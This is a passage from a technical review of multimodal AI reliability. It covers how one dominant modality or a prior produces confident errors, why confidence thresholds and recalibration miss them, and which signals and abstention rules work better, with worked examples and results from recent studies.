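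The rates depended strongly on the data. For CPM-Nets, a classifier designed to handle missing modalities, the rate was 3% on a dataset of birds and 44% on a dataset of other animals. For MIWAE, which fills in missing data before classifying, the rate ranged from 13% to 39% across the five datasets.

The modality that caused the problem also varied from sample to sample. In one sample, confidence rose without the first modality, and in another, without the second. Giving one modality less weight everywhere would therefore help some samples and harm others. Ma and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective for each sample:

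penalty = max(0, confidence with fewer modalities − confidence with more modalities)

total loss = classification loss + λ × sum of penalties

The number λ sets how much the penalties count. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident with the image alone and 70% confident with both image and text. The penalty is 0.2. If the figures are reversed, the penalty is 0, because the formula never penalizes a model for becoming less confident when it loses information. Without this limit, training would reward ever lower confidence on incomplete inputs, even when one modality is enough to determine the answer.

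The penalty lowered the rate from 39% to 15% for CPM-Nets on a dataset of faces, and from 39% to 8% for MIWAE on a dataset of Android software. The classifiers were also more accurate on noisy data. When Ma and colleagues added strong noise to the first modality of the bird data, average accuracy was 81% with the penalty and 71% without it, though results varied considerably between runs.

When modalities conflict, the penalty treats even a justified drop in confidence as an error. The classifier can also avoid the penalty by lowering its confidence with one modality or raising its confidence with both, but raising it with both makes overconfidence in conflicts worse.

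### When one confident modality misleads the others

When modalities conflict, a wrong prediction made with high confidence from one modality can outweigh correct predictions made with lower confidence from several others. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this "modality sabotage" and studies it in emotion recognition, using video clips of people talking. In four separate requests, a language model received a transcript, a description of the voice, a description of the face, and all three together. For each request, it listed possible emotions with a confidence from 1 to 100. The system then added up the confidence for each emotion across the requests and chose the emotion with the highest total.

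In the following invented example, three of the four requests favor "sad", but the voice decides the result:

| Input | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50 | 20 |
| Voice | 0 | 95 |
| Face | 40 | 30 |
| All three | 45 | 35 |
| Total | 135 | 180 |

Zhang and colleagues define potential sabotage as a modality assigning at least 70% of its total confidence to a wrong answer. They call the sabotage successful if the combined answer is the same wrong one. In their tests with GPT-5 nano, the voice was the most frequent saboteur, and the transcript contributed most to correct answers.

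Despite their names, these labels do not establish causation. Several modalities may support the same wrong answer, so even successful sabotage does not prove that one of them caused the error. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues mainly report potential sabotage, which counts confident errors by a single modality even when the combined answer is right. This measures misplaced confidence within a modality and gives an upper limit on the damage. The voice also reached the model only as a written description from another AI model, and that description may have contributed to the errors.

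The study also tested whether models can recognize poor inputs. For each request, the language model rated the quality of its data, considering problems such as a noisy transcript or a hidden face. Zhang and colleagues then gave inputs with lower ratings less weight. This rarely improved the first choice, and it lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 8 percentage points on MELD, a dataset of sitcom scenes. The ratings were only weakly related to whether the answers were right, so they could not replace a separate check of the inputs.

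### Conflicts without a warning

*C³PO* (2026) tested ten models that process video, sound and text together, and attributed 86% to 95% of their failures to following one modality and ignoring the others. Most of the rest came from combining the modalities incompletely.

The models seemed to do much better when they were warned about the conflict. In one type of question, the sound contradicted the video, but a spoken disclaimer identified the evidence to disregard, such as a ruler in the picture that was only illustrative. The models answered 61.6% of these questions correctly. In another type, a voice confidently gave the wrong cause for an event in the video, nothing in the words signaled the error, and accuracy was 5.5%. The first type also included a still image that could settle the disagreement, so the disclaimer may explain only part of the difference.

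These results are about accuracy, and the evidence on confidence is less precise. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports in its error analysis that when most or all of a model's inputs were corrupted and no longer belonged together, the models often combined them into a confident story and rarely checked whether the modalities agreed. This resembles a mirage, except that the model has inputs and invents the connection between them.

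*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) sets out a way to put numbers on such cases. Models answer with clean and corrupted inputs and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The overconfident error rate is then

overconfident errors = wrong answers given with high confidence / all wrong answers

A separate test adds a clean but unrelated input, such as a random recording, to a question the model can already answer. If the answer changes, the model is using evidence it should disregard. The overconfident error rate does not show whether a conflict lowered the model's confidence, since a model that always reports high confidence has a rate of 100% with or without a conflict. Measuring the effect of the conflict would require comparing confidence on the same question when the image and the text agree and when they disagree, while keeping each source equally clear.

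## What monitoring by confidence misses

A confidence monitor passes answers whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for checking. The case against relying on it when one input dominates is short:

- The monitor catches an error only if the error's confidence is below the threshold.
- Errors from modality dominance often have high confidence.
- Rescaling all the scores with an increasing function keeps them in the same order.
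- Recalibration of this kind therefore cannot catch these errors unless the person also checks every answer with the same or lower confidence.

Only the claim that errors from dominance have high confidence needs support from experiments, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them with 95% confidence and 40 with 70%. Six of the 60 are wrong because the model followed its prior, and ten of the 40 are wrong for other reasons. If a person checks every answer with confidence below 80%, they check 40 answers and find ten of the 16 errors. The developer then recalibrates the model, so that 95% becomes 90% and 70% becomes 75%, which are the true accuracies of the two groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.05 to 0, but the person still checks the same 40 answers and misses the same six errors. A threshold above 90% would catch them, but the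 person would have to check all 100 answers.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this shortfall against a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer above every wrong one. If a model's overall accuracy is a and the system passes a share c of its answers, then

best possible accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c otherwise

In the example, the model's overall accuracy a is 84% and the share of answers that pass, c, is 60%, so a perfect ranking would pass only right answers. In fact, 90% of the answers that pass are right, a gap of 10 percentage points. Part of the gap can come from questions without a clear answer or from a model too weak for the task. Any increasing rescaling of the confidence scores leaves the part caused by bad ranking unchanged.

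### Recalibration and ranking

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, show that good calibration can do little for a monitor. They tested eight open models on 2,012 questions about medical images and recalibrated the confidence scores with Platt scaling, which passes each score through a fitted S-shaped curve. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, the average ECE of the mid-sized models fell from 0.419 to 0.042, but the AUROC did not change. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.710 before and after.

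Temperature scaling is a partial exception. With two possible answers, it keeps all cases in the same order. With more, the confidence in the top answer also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, so a new temperature can change the order. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four possible answers:

| Image | Probabilities, largest first | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.3 | At T = 3 |
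|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.38, 0.30, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

At a temperature of 0.3, image B moves above image A in the ranking because A's top answer has a close runner-up and B's doesn't. At a temperature of 3, B ranks last.

In practice the effect is small. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Some recalibration methods even make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for instance, gives all scores within a range the same value, which erases their order.

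Temperature scaling also uses only the model's output probabilities. If a model outputs the same probabilities for a picture of a parrot and a picture of an eagle, with 99% on "parrot", its confidence will be the same for both pictures at any temperature.

### When unusual cases become common

Operators often don't know the right answers once a system is in use, so they estimate its accuracy from its average confidence:

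estimated accuracy = (1/n) × Σ confidence

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that estimating accuracy from a model's confidence gives too high a figure when the model is overconfident. It also argues that existing versions of this method work poorly when some classes are much rarer than others, as is common in medical images.

A strong prior does harm in rare cases. If other birds become more common, a model that always answers "parrot" with 95% confidence makes more errors, but the accuracy estimated from its confidence stays at 95%, so no alarm goes off.

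*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that confidence monitoring can detect changes in the inputs that make the model less certain. It fails when the relation between inputs and right answers changes, because the model can stay confident in answers that are now wrong. When the mix of pictures changes, that relation stays the same for a person looking at them, since a picture of an eagle still shows an eagle. But it changes for a model that uses only the question, because the same question now more often has a different answer. Dominance can therefore prevent average confidence from revealing an ordinary change in the mix of pictures.

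One alternative is to track how often models disagree with each other on new inputs, which also doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, its version of this method detects harmful changes. But the method helps little if all the models share the same prior and so make the same mistake.

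### Confident errors that ignore the relevant region

Zhang's blurring experiment is the most direct test of whether models are confident when they ignore the image. Zhang calls the sensitivity measure described earlier the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI). It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. It is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit. If a blur lowers the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of the only other answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the VSI is 0.23.

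The index was below 0.05 in the 40% to 97% of cases that Zhang counts as insensitive. One possible reason is that the vision encoder does not detect the blur. To test this, Zhang took 83 images with a low index for Qwen3-VL-8B and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's encoder to tell blurred images from originals. The classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's most likely token changed for only 2% to 11% of the same images. For images with a high index, the classifiers were right 86% to 91% of the time.

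Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the classifier's accuracy, gets a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for every model, and concludes that the information reaches the encoder but often not the output. The subtraction exaggerates the difference, because a classifier that guessed would be right half the time. Detecting a blur is also easier than reading what it hides, and the rest of the picture may be enough to answer the question. The encoders do register the change, but the experiment does not show that the models failed to use evidence they needed.

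The most important cases for a monitor to catch are those where the model is also wrong and confident. Zhang took the 20% of cases with the lowest index on each test and counted the wrong answers whose token confidence was above the model's median. These errors made up 5–15% of that group on POPE, 10–25% on MMVP, and 25–30% for most models on HallusionBench, a test with many charts and illusions. A monitor that flags only answers below the median confidence would miss all of them.

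Some of these errors would appear even if insensitivity played no role. If a model is wrong half the time and its confidence is unrelated to its errors, 25% of its answers will be wrong with above-median confidence. Three of the six models were wrong on at least half the HallusionBench questions. A comparison on POPE is more informative. Confident errors were about twice as common among the insensitive cases as in an equally large group of cases with the highest index.

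Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same cases. The rank correlation between two models' indices averaged 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. Three models were all insensitive, wrong and confident in only 11 cases, but a monitor that compared the three models would miss errors they share.

### Where token confidence works better

The same paper contains strong evidence in favor of plain token confidence. Zhang compared signals across 18 combinations of six models and three tests, and token confidence was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones in 10 of them. The VSI was the best on its own in one, and in the other seven the winner combined several signals, including the VSI. The table gives the AUROC for six of the combinations:

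| Model | Test | Token confidence | VSI, relevant region | VSI, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | POPE | 0.853 | 0.541 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | POPE | 0.820 | 0.417 | 0.550 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 0.796 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Idefics3-8B | MMVP | 0.583 | 0.458 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 0.544 | 0.591 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMVP | 0.496 | 0.583 | 0.651 |

The best signal was often still a poor one. In seven of its ten wins, token confidence had an AUROC below 0.67.

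Two other results limit what the index can show. As noted earlier, only about 6% of cases stayed insensitive when Zhang blurred the whole picture. The index also did best on small samples. On MMStar, a multiple-choice test, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-32B was 0.85 in mathematics and 0.87 in science, but those figures came from only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5, the mathematics AUROC was 0.29, which means that low sensitivity was associated with right answers.

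Zhang also left out answers that the software could not interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got stuck repeating one token on 333 of 500 POPE questions, so its results on that test come from the remaining 167. Zhang recommends using the index as one component of a monitor and testing it on each model and task.

Other studies suggest that dominance explains only some confident errors. Xiao and colleagues reviewed the confident errors of their own trained models and found that most came from misread or invented visual details. Two smaller groups came from faulty reasoning and from the prior overriding the image. In Ferdous's tests, token confidence often detected errors well, but those errors came from damaged photographs, and a blurred picture gives a model more reason to be uncertain than a sharp one that contradicts its prior.

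The argument against confidence monitoring therefore holds for one group of errors, whose size depends on the model and the task. To measure that size, an operator has to change the images and see which confident answers stay the same.

### Internal activity and repeated questions

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, compared several signals on the same questions. They used 1,000 yes/no questions from a version of POPE that tempts models to report objects that are not there. This is the AUROC of four signals:

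| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated the model's attention to the image is | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Token confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Attention maps, which many tools display to show which parts of an image a model attended to, predicted errors no better than guessing. The classifier was excellent for two of the models, so their internal activity contained information about their errors that token confidence hardly reflected. Using the classifier requires access to that activity and a set of questions with known answers, which rules it out for most users of proprietary models.

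Token confidence outperformed the classifier on some other tests. For PaliGemma, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.892 on ordinary questions about photographs and 0.859 on questions about text in images, compared with 0.795 and 0.806 for the classifier. The classifier beat token confidence in seven of the 12 combinations of models and tests.

The two studies also report different results for the same model on the same benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.796 in tests by Zhang and 0.541 in tests by Mann and colleagues. The studies used different selections of questions, which may explain part of the difference. In any case, a published AUROC is a poor guide to how well token confidence will work in a new setting.

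Asking the model the same question ten times needs no internal access, but it takes ten times the compute and misses mistakes that the model repeats. Even when all ten answers agreed, they were wrong 9.2% of the time. Agreement was less reliable still on medical images, where Byun and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B each question 20 times. On average, 94% of the answers matched the most common one, but that answer was right only 60.5% of the time.

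### Adding noise to the image

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, try to expose such repeated mistakes by changing the picture slightly each time. In one example, the model calls a pictured bag a pouch. Asking again with the same picture produces "pouch" every time, because that word has nearly all the probability and random sampling almost never picks another. With small changes to the picture, the answers vary between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

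Their method makes ten copies of the image with a little random noise, asks the same question about each, and groups answers that mean the same. If w is the share of answers in a group and d is the difference in meaning between two groups' typical answers, then

uncertainty = Σ wⱼ × wₖ × d(j, k), summed over all pairs of different groups in both orders

Suppose six of ten answers are "pouch", four are "bag", and the difference in meaning between the two is 0.5. The uncertainty is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the uncertainty is 0.

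The question's wording stays fixed because a monitor that rephrases questions may measure how sensitive the model is to phrasing. When Huy and colleagues varied both the wording and the image for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answers grouped more by wording than by image. On average, 54% of the answers in a group came from a single wording and 39% from a single version of the image.

The method did well on Vo and colleagues' images of altered animals and logos, for which models usually give the expected number rather than the one shown. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method's AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.728 for repeated sampling without noise and 0.722 for stated confidence. On VILP, a test whose questions suggest an answer that the image contradicts, the figures were 0.650, 0.535 and 0.521. For Gemma3 on VILP, noise raised the AUROC only from 0.660 to 0.665. The method requires ten extra answers per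 question and a second model to judge which answers mean the same.

At first sight, this method contradicts the Visual Sensitivity Index. One treats a stable answer as a good sign, and the other treats it as a warning. The difference is in how much of the evidence the change removes:

| What the answer rests on | After a little noise | After removing the relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence in the image | Stays the same | Changes |
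| Weak evidence in the image | Often changes | Changes |
| A strong prior | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Testing with noise alone cannot distinguish clear evidence from a strong prior. The good results on altered objects suggest that, for many of those errors, a small change was enough to change the answer. But a model that is certain of "parrot" whatever the picture shows would still get an uncertainty of 0.

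### Combining confidence with a hallucination score

Byun and colleagues add a second signal to the confidence score, so that recalibration can change the order of the answers. They sample ten answers with the original medical image and ten with a slightly altered copy, and compute a hallucination score h from the contrast between the two sets. A higher score means that the answer is less likely to come from the image. They then calculate a new confidence from the old one, c:

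new confidence = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and the constants a, b and d are fitted to questions with known answers. In all 160 fits, higher confidence never counted against an answer, and a higher hallucination score never counted in its favor.

Suppose a is 4, b is −2 and d is −1. An answer with 95% confidence and a hallucination score of 1.5 gets a new confidence of 45%, while one with 80% confidence and a score of 0.2 gets 86%. The second answer now ranks above the first. Platt scaling could not reverse their order, because it uses only the original confidence, c.

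The benefit depended on the type of question. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence for three of the eight models:

| Model | Open-ended, before | Open-ended, after | Yes/no, before | Yes/no, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 | 0.771 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.614 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.545 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.558 | 0.547 |

Averaged over all models, question types and kinds of confidence, the AUROC rose by 5.3 percentage points. For two of the models in the table, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" was a more useful second signal on yes/no questions than the hallucination score.

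The method needs few labels. Between 10 and 25 questions with known answers gave most of the benefit, and the results were stable from about 100 to 200. The larger burden is generating 20 extra answers per question, though a system can do this in parallel to avoid a delay. An AUROC of 0.77 still means that a wrong answer outranks a right one in about a quarter of pairs, so many errors would pass.

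### Comparing the answers from each modality

Getting an answer from each modality alone and comparing the answers is a more direct way to find conflicts. Wang and colleagues, whose model judged sentiment from words, voice and face, found that this works much better than looking for signs of conflict in the combined model's internal activity. On one dataset, the face-only answer contradicted the words-only answer in 73% of cases with a conflict and 27% of cases without one. Across their datasets, disagreement between modalities separated conflicts from other cases with an AUROC of up to 0.92.

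The number of false alarms depends on how common conflicts are. If 10% of inputs contain a conflict, a monitor with these rates correctly flags 7.3% of all inputs and wrongly flags 24.3%. It would send nearly a third of all inputs to a person, and fewer than one in four of those would contain a conflict.

Conflict between modalities also does not always lead to an error. *CheXFuse* (2026) trained models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal from the image, from a masked version of the written report, or from both. In 38 cases, the image-only and text-only models gave opposite answers in all three training runs. The model that used both inputs was right in 37 of them, so a doctor who checked all 38 would have found one error.

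The combined model gave the same answer as the text-only model in all 38 cases, including the one where the image was right. Its accuracy can't show whether it combined the sources well or simply followed the text, which was nearly always right on this test. If the reports became less reliable after deployment, a model that follows the text would make more errors in these cases, and disagreement between the modalities might be the only warning.

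In a question like the one about the pirate's bird, the second source is the model's prior, so there is no separate text to compare with the image. An operator can instead ask the question again without the image, and once more with only a close-up of the bird. If the model answers "parrot" both with the full picture and with no picture, but "eagle" with the close-up, the prior has probably overridden the image. This check flags fewer cases than a simple comparison because it ignores conflicts in which the model followed the image. It requires two extra runs and a way to find the right part of the picture, and it can raise a false alarm when the close-up cuts out real evidence in the surroundings.

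## When a model should abstain

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and an abstention scores 0. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. The model should then answer only when p, its probability of being right, is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 when c is 1, 0.9 when c is 9, and 0.99 when c is 99. If abstaining also does harm, for instance because a patient has to wait, and so loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (1 + c), which is 0.85 when c is 9 and d is 0.5.

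Ortiz traces the rule to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best threshold for a system that is penalized for abstaining. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead et al., 2022) applied the approach to questions about images. According to Ortiz, the paper found that a model using a simple threshold on its output probabilities can end up answering very few questions when the error rate has to be low.

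### Why the prior is not enough

The abstention rule requires the probability that an answer is right given both the question and the image, but a model that relies on its prior supplies the probability given the question alone.

Suppose 95% of the chest X-rays that a system receives are normal. A model that ignores the images and always answers "normal" with 95% confidence is calibrated, like the earlier model that always answers "parrot", and all its answers pass a threshold of 0.9. Over 1,000 X-rays it scores 950 − 50 × 9 = 500 points. That is better than a model that always abstains, but it misses all 50 abnormal X-rays. A model that uses the images and is right 99% of the time scores 900 points. At a clinic where 30% of the X-rays are abnormal, the model that ignores the images would lose 2,000 points per 1,000 X-rays.

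The threshold is correct for someone who has only the question, but not for someone who also has an X-ray that would have changed the probability for those 50 patients. High confidence is therefore a good reason to answer only if a different image would have lowered it.

Ortiz suggests limiting a model's confidence to the best achievable probability of being right given the available evidence, which the paper calls the "warrant". The paper does not build such a system, and nobody can calculate the warrant exactly for real photographs. Even an exact limit would let a model call an unreadably blurred X-ray normal with 95% confidence if 95% of such X-rays are normal. The user would still need to know that the answer did not come from the image.

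### Weak and contradictory evidence

A low probability does not tell a model what to do instead of answering. Evidence is weak when it fits several answers about equally well. It is contradictory when two sources each strongly support a different answer. Both can lead to a probability of 50%, but they call for different responses:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The evidence is weak, and better evidence is available | Ask for it |
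| The evidence is weak, nothing better is available, and the prior is informative | Answer from the prior and say so |
| Strong sources contradict each other | Report what each one supports |
| The evidence is weak, nothing better is available, and a guess would be useless or dangerous | Decline |

Suppose that 5% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and a blurred X-ray shows a faint shadow that is 1.5 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. This weak evidence raises the odds of pneumonia from 5 to 95 to 7.5 to 95, or about 7%. "No pneumonia" is then 93% likely, which passes a threshold of 0.9, and answering earns 0.27 points on average. But a sharp repeat X-ray that made the model right 99% of the time would raise the average to 0.90, so asking for one is better if the deduction for asking is less than 0.63 points. The threshold rule leaves out this option because it compares answering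 only with abstaining.

If nobody can repeat the X-ray, the model can report that the image is too blurred to judge and that about 7% of such patients have pneumonia. If the penalty for a missed case is 99 points, even a 93% chance that the patient doesn't have pneumonia is too low to rule it out, and the model should decline to give a verdict and refer the patient to a doctor.

Evidence is contradictory when, for example, a sharp X-ray shows clear lungs but the attached report describes pneumonia. If each source favors its answer 20 to 1 and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability of pneumonia is 50%. A sharper picture would not help. The report may belong to another patient or describe an earlier X-ray, or the model may have misread the picture. A useful response would note that the X-ray appears clear but the report describes pneumonia, and recommend checking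 the names and dates on both. A bare refusal would hide the disagreement from the doctor.

The system can respond this way only if it keeps each source's result separate. A combined figure can hide the conflict. Dempster's rule, for example, can leave less belief undecided after the sources contradict each other. The output format also has to allow such a response, since OpenAI found that strict formats made GPT-5.2 more likely to invent an answer than to report a missing image.

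### When to trust one source despite a conflict

Some conflicts are easy to resolve because the question is about only one of the sources. If a doctor asks what an X-ray shows and the lungs look clear, the model should say so even if the written report contradicts the image, but it should mention the contradiction. If the doctor asks whether the patient has pneumonia, the model should consider both the X-ray and the report.

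One source can also be much more reliable than the other. Suppose tests show that a model reads sharp X-rays correctly 98% of the time, while 80% of the attached reports are right for the patient. If there are two equally likely answers and the errors are independent, the model's X-ray reading will be right in 92% of conflicts, so the model can answer at a confidence threshold of 90%. If 90% of the reports are right, the X-ray reading will be right in only 84% of conflicts, and the model should point out the conflict instead of answering.

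These reliability figures must come from cases with known answers, because a model can be certain about a picture it has misread. They also apply only to the setting they came from. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, the written report was right in 37 of 38 conflicts. That would justify trusting the text there, but not in a hospital that often attaches the wrong report.

A source may also be accurate without answering the question. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) describes a video of a real flood with a caption that gives the wrong city and year. The footage and narration agree, but neither can establish where or when the flood happened, whereas a news report from the claimed place and date can. The model should then rely on the report for the location, even if it is more confident about the video.

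### Hidden objects and misleading views

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models abstain at the right times. The researchers built 240 indoor scenes on a computer, so they knew the exact size and position of every object. In one set of pictures, they placed furniture in front of an object and asked about the object's position, distance or size. The correct answer was "cannot determine" when less than 5% of the object was visible.

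In the other set, they compared two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings, and moved the camera toward one of them so that the picture gave plenty of evidence for the wrong size relation. For example, the smaller painting might look larger.

Two figures describe how well a model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that occurred in the targeted cases, and recall is the share of the targeted cases in which it abstained. The table gives both for five of the eight models, in percent:

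| Model | Hidden objects: precision | Hidden objects: recall | Misleading views: precision | Misleading views: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 64 | 47 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 51 | 74 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 21 | 48 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 8 | 62 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 54 | 8 | 83 | 1 |

No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall in either set. Random abstention would have a precision of 22% for hidden objects and 46.6% for misleading views, the shares of cases in which abstaining was correct. The models therefore abstained more selectively than chance when an object was hidden, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 only barely did so when the view was misleading.

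The low recall on misleading views is only partly a failure, because a model can sometimes work out the true size from the geometry of the room. But the models gave the answer that matched the true sizes in only 4% to 33% of cases, and all except GPT-4o followed the apparent size more than half of the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple classifier could easily read the apparent size relation from the internal activations but could barely detect the true one, and a model that does not represent the true relation has no internal conflict on which to base an abstention.

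The same error occurred with real photographs. The researchers took or collected photographs of 35 pairs of objects, each pair from two viewpoints, and asked the models which object was larger. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23. Since the objects do not change size, at least one answer in each contradiction must be wrong, and an operator can detect this without measuring the objects.

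When a prompt told GPT-5-mini to check first whether the evidence was sufficient and the viewpoint reliable, the model recognized 30.4% of the unanswerable questions about hidden objects, up from 8.4%. But its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

For 209 misleading views, adding a second viewpoint raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct answers from 25% to 51%. Adding a map of the distances in the original picture raised it only to 33%, and also increased the share of answers that followed the apparent size. The models could often choose a good second view. When told to choose one of five views, GPT-5.4 picked the most informative 70.9% of the time, but it abstained on only 16.7% of the misleading views, so its main problem was recognizing when it needed another view.

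### Guessing from partial evidence

Most tests of abstention label every question as answerable or unanswerable, which leaves no place for a reasonable guess. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle category in ClueProbe, a video test with 1,721 questions about 598 short clips. In the "guessable" questions, the video does not show the answer but contains a clue that narrows it down. For example, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to a finished section, and the question is what work will follow. The model should guess on these questions and say that it is uncertain.

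When the researchers asked only for a brief answer, each of the ten models gave a definite answer to at least 92.8% of the guessable questions. On average, the answers matched the clue in 76.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% without the video, so the models were using the video. But they presented their answers as guesses in only 1.1% of cases.

By the threshold rule, an answer with a 77% chance of being right should not be stated as fact when the penalty for an error is 9 points. But if the model says "this is a guess" and the user checks the answer as a result, the penalty may be only 2 points. The threshold then drops to 67%, and the guess is worth giving, provided a right guess is still as useful as before.

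The researchers also tried a prompt that explicitly allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal. The table shows how often three models gave the right response to each kind of question, along with two retrained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent:

| Model | Answerable: right answer | Guessable: good guess | Guessable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.4 | 49.8 | 19.6 | 78.0 |
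| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.7 | 24.3 | 34.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.3 | 1.6 | 51.3 | 86.8 |
| Same, trained to refuse | 79.9 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 99.2 |
| Same, trained to guess | 84.4 | 40.4 | 30.8 | 87.3 |

The prompt made every model refuse more unanswerable questions, but the models that refused most of those also tended to refuse the guessable ones. The two retrained versions learned from the same 546 questions and differed only in the target responses for the 147 guessable ones. The version trained to refuse the guessable questions answered almost no unanswerable ones, but it also refused 15.7% of the answerable questions, up from 2.7%. The version trained to give a guess and its clue made no more false refusals than before, but its accuracy on answerable questions still fell, mainly because it sometimes hedged when the video showed the answer.

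ClueProbe also shows that removing the evidence is a poor test of whether a model notices ordinary gaps in it. With the brief-answer prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 73% of questions when the clip was blank but only 40% of a sample of unanswerable questions about real clips. Unlike a blank clip, a real clip that lacks the answer looks normal. With no video, the model refused only 5.2% of the unanswerable questions, a failure similar to the invented images described earlier. Seven of the eight open models were least likely to refuse when the missing event happened before or after the clip, so that no blur or obstacle marked the gap.

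### Confidence thresholds with fewer video frames

Ortiz tested whether a threshold still works when a model receives less evidence. In the experiment on 300 video questions described earlier, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually saw 15 to 18 frames per video. Ortiz repeated it with six:

| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 |
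| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence, because the median did not change when two thirds of the frames disappeared. The table supports a milder conclusion. Confidence should fall with the chance of being right, not with the number of frames. The overall error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points, and average stated confidence fell by about 3 points. The system also answered fewer questions while the error rate among its answers stayed the same, as a threshold is supposed to ensure.

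Even Ortiz's example of the failure is a partial success. With all the frames, the model correctly answered, with a stated confidence of 1.00, that a brown dog was holding a white dog down with its paws. With six frames, it gave a wrong answer at 0.70, just below the threshold of 0.71, so the system would have abstained.

The evidence against token confidence is stronger. In one test, the model saw only frames from the first half of each video, although some questions concerned events in the second half. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average token confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.86, so the gap between confidence and accuracy almost doubled.

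### Looking again before abstaining

A model can sometimes get better evidence from the image it already has. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, let a model zoom in before it decides whether to assert a claim such as "there is a dog in the image". Their score for a claim is

score = average log-probability of the claim's words with the image − the same with a black image

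Subtracting an answer's probability with a black image from its probability with the real image removes most of the prior's contribution. If the model gives "dog" the same probability with both images, the score is 0, however confident the model is.

In a test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model asserted only 18% of all claims when a threshold on this score kept false claims to 5% of those asserted. Half of all the claims were false, so a perfect system would have asserted 50%. The model withheld about two thirds of the true claims.

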